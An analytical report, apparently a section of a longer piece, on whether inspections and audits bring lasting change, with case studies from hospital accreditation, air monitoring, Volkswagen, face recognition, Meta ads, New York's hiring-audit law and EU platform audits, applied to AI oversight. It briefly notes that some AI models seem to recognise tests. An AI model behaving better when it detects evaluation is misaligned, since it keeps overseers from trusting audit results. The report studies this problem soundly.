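Inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, tested whether patients fare differently during these visits. They examined patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals. Among patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those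 admitted in the three weeks before or after.

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated the gap in death rates at 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death in every 830 admissions. Plausible values range from almost zero to 0.22 points. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

The improvement was real, since fewer patients died, but it disappeared soon after the inspectors left, according to Miller in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article about the study. The things inspectors focus on, such as infections caught in hospital, did not improve. The researchers guess that staff paid more attention to everything because they knew someone was watching.

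The comparison may understate the effect. In a study summarised by the Joint Commission, hospitals followed its standards more closely as an inspection approached and less closely afterwards. If care had already improved before the inspectors arrived, it was better than normal in some of the comparison weeks.

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) looked for more durable differences in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*. They compared 3,337 hospitals that paid a private body for accreditation with 1,063 that state agencies reviewed. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6% at state-reviewed hospitals, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for significance. For six kinds of surgery, the death rates were the same. Accredited hospitals readmitted a slightly smaller share of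 medical patients, but patients rated state-reviewed hospitals slightly higher.

These results suggest that paying for a private accreditor brings little extra benefit over a state review. This is uncertain because state-reviewed hospitals tend to be smaller and more rural. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size and location, but the hospitals may differ in other ways. The results also do not show that inspection is useless, because inspectors visit both groups.

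Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, objected that studies should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve, and cited a count in which 135 of 170 published analyses favoured accreditation or certification. The objection is somewhat persuasive for patient ratings, but surely less so for deaths. The count is not very persuasive, because it weights weak and strong studies equally. Lam and colleagues also note that much of the earlier research measured procedures that the Joint Commission emphasises and checks, so a hospital could do well in those studies by preparing for its inspection.

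Research on patient outcomes alone is still fairly favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm. However, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant improvement after accreditation and a possible rise in deaths that it could not clearly explain.

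### Cleaner air on monitored days

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, because each sample takes manual work. It publishes the schedule before the year begins, so anyone can look up which days will be monitored. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellite data for the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, while the unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

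Zou also found no such gap around sites that took measurements every day, and the gap disappeared where a one-in-six-day site closed. These comparisons make coincidence unlikely. The satellite passes only once a day and observes the whole column of air above a site, so it gives only a rough measure of the air people breathe, but this would not readily explain a dip every sixth day.

The average gap is small, but it was above 7% when a county's pollution had exceeded the regulatory standard the month before, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. When pollution is high, they can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day.

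The air really was cleaner on monitored days. After monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days when they would have taken readings and barely changed on other days, which suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions temporarily, not just moving them to another day. Residents benefited a little, but regulators' records made air quality over the whole period look better than it was.

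Sites that took measurements every third day had no statistically significant gap, so more frequent checks may reduce the problem. However, Zou found signs of gaming at some of those sites too. According to the EPA, a site costs roughly $21,000 a year to run with measurements every sixth day and $41,000 with daily measurements.

Some local agencies may have turned off air pollution monitors when they expected high readings, which would improve the official average without making the air cleaner. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for such strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

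### Volkswagen's laboratory results

Volkswagen produced the same kind of result with software that recognised the official laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. Its diesel cars applied their full emissions controls during the test, but the controls were much less effective on the road. In September 2015, the EPA said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal use. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed it, even with more accurate instruments.

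After outside testing found high emissions, Volkswagen told regulators that it could fix the problem and recalled cars for an update. California's regulator then tested updated cars, found that emissions were still too high, and kept pressing until the company admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. Without that follow-up check, the recall would have looked like a proper response to the outside finding.

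### Why some changes lasted

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate why some effects lasted after the inspector left. But the effort needed to maintain each change may explain much of the pattern. An employer may repair a hazard after an inspection, and a guard bolted onto a machine keeps protecting people long after the visit. Paying closer attention on a hospital ward, however, takes effort every day. In the air pollution study, the largest gaps tended to be in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so can presumably slow down for a day without much trouble.

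The timing of inspections probably matters too, and surprise alone is not enough. Hospitals do not know the exact date of an inspection, but after one they can expect at least 18 months before the next. In Gujarat, a back-check could follow any audit visit. Pollution was still lower there six months after the last visit, but the experiment cannot show whether plants had made lasting changes or expected honest audits to continue.

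The organisation being examined had some control over the measurement in the cases where only the readings improved. Gujarat's plants hired their own auditors, local agencies ran the air monitors, and Volkswagen wrote software that could detect an emissions test.

Like a guard on a factory machine, a repaired AI safeguard keeps working without daily effort. It may not last as long, because the company may replace the model within months and the new model needs its own check. Keeping a promise to watch more closely for misuse takes daily effort, like vigilance on a hospital ward, and an auditor who visits once will probably see staff being more careful than usual.

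### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, and frontier AI is unusually different from the plants they studied. It has very few companies. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine, whereas the Gujarat experiment had 473 plants. If a regulator picked four of the nine at random for stricter audits and later ranked all nine by safety, there would be 20 possible pairs of one audited and one unaudited company. The audited company would have to be the safer one in at least 18 of those pairs for the difference to pass even a one-sided 5% significance test. Such a test would reliably detect only a very large effect and would probably miss one the size of California's 9.4%.

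The worst harms are also rare, or have not happened yet. Barnett and colleagues needed about 1.7 million hospital admissions to detect a small change in deaths. If nine AI companies operated for five years without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of about 6% per company per year. This generously assumes that the risk is constant and independent across companies. A clean record over a few years is therefore very little evidence of whether the audits worked.

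Researchers can instead count something more frequent, such as how often a jailbreak succeeds. The Gujarat study similarly measured pollutants rather than illness. But a large body of research links pollution to disease, while the link between a successful jailbreak and actual harm is much less certain.

Gujarat also had a fixed legal limit for particles, and a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney ten days later. An AI developer may change its model or safeguards in that time, so two honest testers could get different results. Preserving an exact copy of the tested system would make back-checks easier. AI has an advantage over a textile factory here, because testers can run the same copy thousands of times without stopping production.

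The Volkswagen case seems closest to AI, because some models also seem to recognise tests. However, Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, while a model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone at the company intending it. Finding this behaviour in a model would not prove bad faith, and a fine would not necessarily give the developer a way to remove it.

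The Gujarat reform would also need changes to suit AI auditing, whoever pays for it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. They also think auditors in a market with few firms may have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without oversight. Both points apply to frontier AI, which is technically difficult to audit and has few qualified evaluators. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year. Random assignment among a handful of evaluators, some of which already take money from developers, would do less to break up overly close relationships between evaluators and developers.

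## What happened after public audits of commercial algorithms

Gujarat's pollution regulator could close a plant after a bad audit, but a researcher who finds a fault in a commercial algorithm has no such power and usually has to rely on publicity. The researcher tests the product from outside, publishes the results and names the company. Customers may then threaten to leave, employees may complain, competitors may advertise better results and regulators may investigate. If this pressure harms the company more than a repair would, the company has a reason to repair the product. It may issue a reassuring press release before it fixes anything, so somebody has to test the product again to see whether it has changed.

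### Gender Shades and its retest

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two existing sets of test photographs, so a product could do badly on darker skin and still score well on them.

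They therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and whose populations had mostly very dark or very light skin. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the rest "darker". About 46% of the people were darker-skinned and 45% were women.

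The products classified between 88% and 94% of all the faces correctly, but they misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the set but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. Poor photographs from the African parliaments do not fully explain this pattern, because it also appeared among South African members alone, whose portraits were good. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin tone itself caused the errors, since darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

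The researchers disclosed the results roughly as security experts disclose a software flaw. In December 2017 they sent the companies a version of the paper that didn't name them, giving each time to respond. *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies in February 2018. Naming several competitors at once was meant to add pressure, since a company that did nothing might soon have the worst product of the three.

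*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. By then, all three companies from the first audit had released new versions, IBM 66 days after the private warning and the other two after about 190 days. The second audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not covered.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
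|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The products on sale had clearly changed a lot, but the companies' public statements were a poor guide to how much. Megvii seemed the least responsive of the three companies, at least in English-language sources, yet it made the largest improvement for darker-skinned women. IBM published a replication of the audit in which its new version misclassified only 3.46% of darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate in the auditors' retest. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

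It is harder to show that the audit caused the improvement, because the whole industry may have been getting better during the fifteen months between the two tests. The poor results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that progress was not automatic, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast from a worse start. The researchers chose Amazon because police were using its product and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the audit, so the two were not a random comparison group either.

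IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which came within months of the warning, so the audit probably sped up the repair. Darker-skinned women saw the biggest gains, but this is weaker evidence of the audit's influence than it looks, since the products had almost no errors left to remove for lighter-skinned men.

The retest covered only one task, guessing a person's sex, and one set of faces. The companies did not have the test photographs, but the 2018 paper explained how to assemble them from public websites, so a company could have tuned its product to very similar images. The portraits were also unusually easy to classify because they were well lit and the people faced the camera. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It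 found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. None of these tests measured what happened to people when police or employers used the software.

IBM's effort to make its training data more diverse also harmed some people's privacy, because the company built a dataset of faces from Flickr photos without the subjects' consent.

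### The 2020 pauses in police sales

In June 2020, IBM withdrew from the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. These are much bigger changes than a software update, and campaigners often count them among the audit's results.

The announcements came more than two years after the audit, during mass protests in the United States against racism and police violence. The protests seem to explain the timing better than the audit does. Microsoft had almost eliminated its errors on the audit's test by 2018, so a bad score can't have been its immediate reason for stopping sales to police.

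The audit may have contributed to the companies' decisions to pause, because it gave their critics well-known evidence to cite when the protests began. Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling the technology to police had already cited it, as had Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. It is not known whether the companies would have paused without the audit.

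IBM's withdrawal also ended any chance of checking whether its repair lasted, because the company shut down the service that the researchers had tested.

### A health-care algorithm and an uncertain repair

In a 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, the physician Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined a commercial product that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It gave each patient a risk score, and patients with very high scores automatically qualified for consideration. Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had records from a large hospital that used the product, so they could compare its scores with how ill the patients actually were.

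At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Near the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care without using race, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' need, even though it predicted cost fairly accurately. The researchers calculated that removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

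The paper did not name the manufacturer, though reporters soon identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. By then the researchers had contacted the company privately, and it had confirmed the result in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

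The 84% figure came from an experiment on stored data, though people often cite it as if hospitals had received the improved version. The paper doesn't show that the company put the new version on sale, that hospitals installed it or that more Black patients got extra care, and there seems to be no public retest of the product in use. The company may have fixed the product without announcing it, or not fixed it at all. A retest would need another hospital willing to share its records. The products in Gender Shades were easier to retest because anyone could pay to send them photographs.

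### Discrimination in Facebook's ad delivery

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and Facebook's software then decides who among them sees it. Journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics found that this second step could discriminate even when the advertiser had not requested it. Researchers led by Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski ran pairs of ads with the same target audience and found that the software delivered them to audiences skewed by race and sex.

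In 2019, Facebook settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance. As a first repair, the company then offered housing advertisers "Special Ad Audiences", a tool meant to find people similar to their existing customers without discriminating. Sapiezynski and others tested the tool and found that the bias persisted.

In June 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, reached a second settlement, this one with the US Department of Justice. The department alleged that Meta had discriminated in housing ads by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. Meta agreed to stop using the special tool for housing ads and to build a new system to reduce disparities in delivery. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta. Its more serious obligation was to meet numerical targets under court supervision, which the department said would last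 until June 27, 2026.

Meta called the new system the Variance Reduction System. It begins by estimating what share of an ad's views each group should receive, based on how many ads of any kind the group's members in the target audience saw over the previous 30 days. It compares this with the share the group is actually receiving:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |expected share − actual share|

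If men and women should each receive half the views, and men receive 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. To correct the ad, Meta would have to move a tenth of all views from women to men. It does this by changing the ad's bid for each viewer in Facebook's automatic auctions. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

The settlement requires 81% of housing ads with more than 1,000 views to have a racial variance of no more than 10%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that 85.5% of such ads met the limit from May to August 2024, and that Meta had also met its other targets. Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the government's consent. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It also tested the method with artificial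 data, but it placed no ads of its own, so it could do little to check Meta's totals.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues, who have no tie to Meta, tested its system for reducing discrimination. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as a hair product, golf, universities and insurance, and turned the system on for one ad in each pair by labelling it as a housing ad. In the 18 pairs used to measure race, racial variance was always above 10% without the system. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15.

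The researchers could not see the shares that Meta was aiming for, so they estimated them from the average delivery of ads that used the system. This method assumes the system works, so it may make the results look somewhat better than they are. But the change was too large for that assumption alone to explain. Black users received 60% to 65% of the hair ad's views without the system and 43% to 44% with it. Meta had changed what its software did, and the change was still affecting ad delivery long after the news coverage.

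The results for job and credit ads were much worse. Meta had extended the system to them voluntarily, without a legal target. When the researchers labelled the same hair ad as a job or credit ad, Black users received 55% to 60% of the views, close to the result without the system. The test was small, with one ad on three audiences, but the comparison is unusually direct because the company, the ad and the advertised safeguard were the same. The large improvement appeared only where a court could enforce it.

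Even for housing, meeting the target did not necessarily mean that more people saw the ads. Across all the pairs, switching the system on reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair ad, both groups saw less of it. The system made delivery more equal partly by reducing it to both groups, which looks a lot like the means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell describe.

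The settlement's targets allow this because they count views instead of people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as equal. The targets also give a small ad the same weight as a huge one. Imana and colleagues calculated from data on about 33,000 political ads that a company could leave out the largest 19% of ads, still meet an 81% target, and leave 79% of all views uncorrected. They have no evidence that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's reported percentages would not reveal it. They also tried dividing an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. This suggests that Meta's design caused the loss of reach, since a fair system could avoid it.

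Upturn's *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) points out that the system protects against disparities by sex and estimated race but not by disability or national origin, although the government's complaint included both. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) found racial discrimination in Meta's delivery of ads for real schools, a type of ad the settlement does not cover.

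The court's supervision was due to end in June 2026, and all the independent tests took place before then. They cannot show whether Meta kept the system running and maintained its performance once the company no longer had to report its results.

### Which audits lead to change

Most audits are less well known than these cases. For *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultants. They concluded that only some audits led to real accountability. The effects of the academic studies were often unclear, and the academic auditors rarely demanded a particular change when they presented their results.

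Audits seemed to achieve more when they named a company and asked for something specific, and when the auditors worked with people who could sue, campaign or regulate. Technical quality and timing mattered less. For example, the recruitment company HireVue hired an outside firm to audit its hiring software, and later stopped using facial analysis. But it announced changes only after a privacy group had complained to a federal regulator, so the audit may not have been the cause. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit.

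Birhane and colleagues judged journalism the most effective kind of auditing. That may be right, since reporters are good at getting attention, but the comparison favors journalism. They studied two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, but collected every academic study they could find at a range of conferences, including many that hardly anyone outside the field would have read. A sample of ordinary newspaper investigations might have seemed much less effective.

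The same problem affects almost any argument from well-known cases, because an audit often becomes well known when a company responds to it. Suppose researchers publish 200 audits and 10 of them lead to a repair. If those 10 become famous, along with 5 that changed nothing, two thirds of the famous audits will have worked, while the true success rate is 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

Success can make an audit famous, but publicity is also how these audits are supposed to work, so fame may well increase an audit's effect. Separating these two explanations would require listing audits when they are published, before anyone knows the outcome, and then retesting all the products, including the ones nobody wrote about. That would also detect fixes that companies never announced, which lists of successful audits miss.

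Even a complete list of published audits would leave out the systems that nobody examined. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms used in public settings and found that 25 concerned search engines and 12 advertising, while few covered TikTok, LinkedIn or Twitter. Researchers can test a search engine from their desks, but they have far less chance of testing a product that only hospitals or banks can use, so its maker has less reason to fear an audit.

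## What legally required algorithm audits produced in New York and the European Union

If outside researchers cannot test a system, such as the software an employer uses to sort job applications, legislators can require the organisation that runs it to commission an audit and publish the result. New York City has required this of employers since 2023. The European Union requires it of the largest online platforms, which published their first audits in late 2024.

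### New York's hiring law and the impact ratio

Local Law 144 covers employers that let software score or select job applicants. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

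Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. New York's law has no threshold, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. The employer in the example must publish the 0.6 ratio but can keep using the tool without improving it.

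### Null compliance

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

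The study can't show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the software's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is exempt, even if a competitor using identical software is not. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to tell anyone their decision.

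Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or the law did not apply. If an employer's website shows no audit, an applicant cannot tell whether the employer uses no hiring software, has decided that its software plays too small a role for the law to apply, or has hidden a bad audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said, perhaps correctly, that the law did not apply to them.

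Auditors know more about what employers don't publish. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed some of them for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Interviewees also thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Auditors have some reason to describe employers as evasive, since stricter enforcement would bring them business, but they were describing their own clients.

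An employer with a bad result has good reason to hide it. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and the published ratio would help the plaintiff. The law requires publication but sets no standard for the result, so publishing is risky for the employers whose tools most need fixing.

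### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 ratios were low, because the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed had about 30 ratios each. If low ratios were scattered at random at that rate, about half of such reports would contain one. Some employers evidently do publish unflattering figures, though nobody knows how many worse ones they withhold.

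The figures are often unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120 = 0.375 and their ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that missing data like this might push 70% of the ratios they could check below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants were divided between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share would fall to 28%.

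Some audits had even less to do with real hiring. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when they have too few real applicants, and at least one audit generated its scores at random. Random scores will be about equal across groups, whatever the software does. An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies, so its audit may include few or none of its own applicants.

Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group.

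Repeated audits could at least show whether a tool was improving. The law bars employers from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tools, decided that the law didn't apply to them, or stopped publishing reports.

### One breach or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found 17 potential breaches, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

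They were potential breaches because the state auditors, too, had to judge whether each tool fell under the law, but the gap is too wide for a few borderline cases to explain. The city had particular trouble catching employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and also criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

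According to DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these bias audits, the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). DCI and DLA Piper told employers to prepare for tougher enforcement. In August 2026, a legal note from the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, still cited the audit's findings of "significant enforcement gaps". There seems to be no public retest of the 32 companies, so it is hard to say whether the department now catches more violations.

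The clearest change in practice was that some employers stopped using hiring software. Some did so even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, because people took over the decisions and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

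### How the European audits work

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms operate, including how they handle illegal content, advertising and recommendations. Its strictest rules cover services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year, these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, such as harm to children or elections, and take steps to reduce them. They must also commission an audit of whether they comply with the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as one of these services in August 2026. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026), and will then have to commission these audits.

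The platform chooses and pays its auditor, and must verify the auditor's independence, as EU Reporter explains in *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. For each duty under the Act, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one, but can decline to give an opinion if it lacks evidence. Whenever an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The platform then has a month to write an audit implementation report setting out what it will change. It may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

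### What the auditors checked

The accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Daniel Holznagel, a lawyer who read most of the reports, found them long and unambitious. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), he observes that EY and Meta agreed in writing that EY would not interpret the law. Where the Act uses a vague word, EY relied on Meta's definition, so it was mostly checking whether Meta followed its own policy. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's threshold was seven violations in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour block. EY reported this but did not say whether it was good enough.

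Holznagel also found little testing. EY described inspecting one submission to check whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content, when it could have filed hundreds of reports and recorded what happened to each. In the YouTube audit, EY said it expressed no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. This omission is especially hard to defend because the law had given auditors access to these systems so that somebody outside the company could examine them.

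Auditors treated the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk similarly. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025), a review of all 19 reports, found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk with a safeguard. Platforms must also assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, which a platform could fully address by editing a policy document. They did not say whether any past launch should have had an assessment.

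### X replaces a critical auditor

The social media platform X had a more demanding auditor, FTI Consulting. The Commission was already investigating how X managed systemic risk. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte advises auditors to withhold opinions in many cases that the Commission is investigating, because it may hold evidence they have not seen. As a result, auditors gave no opinion on the main systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

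FTI gave its opinions anyway, and X was the only platform in the first round to receive negative opinions on those duties. Among other things, FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system affected the risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it.

X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. X may have had other reasons for the change, and Albert notes that some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. But only X and AliExpress, of the 19 platforms, changed auditors. Factories in Gujarat were also free to choose a more agreeable auditor until the experiment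 there removed that choice.

### Three rounds of opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works, but not all of its figures are encouraging.

| Duty | Negative opinions, first round | Negative opinions, second round |
|---|---|---|
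| All duties | 11% | 6% |
| Explaining to users why the platform restricted their content | 26% | 5% |
| Avoiding manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Offering recommendations that don't use profiling | 22% | 0% |
| Giving priority to reports from approved expert organisations | 0% | 23% |
| Telling people promptly what the platform decided about their report, and how to appeal | 15% | 43% |

Some of the overall improvement comes from a change in which platforms were counted. The second round added four, including the pornography site Stripchat, which received only positive opinions. The percentages also seem to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. X had rejected FTI's advice on systemic risk, yet in the second round it received no negative opinion on any individual duty.

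Platforms did record real changes. Several stopped showing advertisements to minors, and others added contact points and more languages. Most now disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, though often without explaining how much each factor counts. The audits may have prompted some of these changes, but the Act's rules and the Commission's investigations came in the same period, and there is no comparison group to separate their effects. KPMG itself finds only limited evidence of lasting fixes to how platforms handle illegal content.

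A better audit opinion may also mean less than it appears to. Campaigners complained that Facebook's option to turn off profiling did not stay on. Holznagel points out that EY's first audit of Facebook did not mention this problem. The jump in negative opinions about notifications may have happened because auditors looked harder, not because platforms got worse.

The civil liberties group Liberties compared the platforms' own risk assessments from the first two rounds and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. This topic is narrow, but a platform's audit opinion on it could easily improve without any change in practice.

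Platforms were still publishing their third round of risk reports in December 2026. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most platforms now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify the ages of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

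### What the Commission acted on

The Commission has mostly gathered its own evidence against platforms, though they would have reason to take audits seriously if it punished them for failures the audits found. By January 2026 it had opened 15 investigations, which KPMG attributes to answers to 58 formal requests for information. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, after an investigation that began in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits came out. Albert notes that such decisions rest on the Commission's own legal findings, though audits may contribute to the background. Outsiders cannot see how much Commission staff use the audits.

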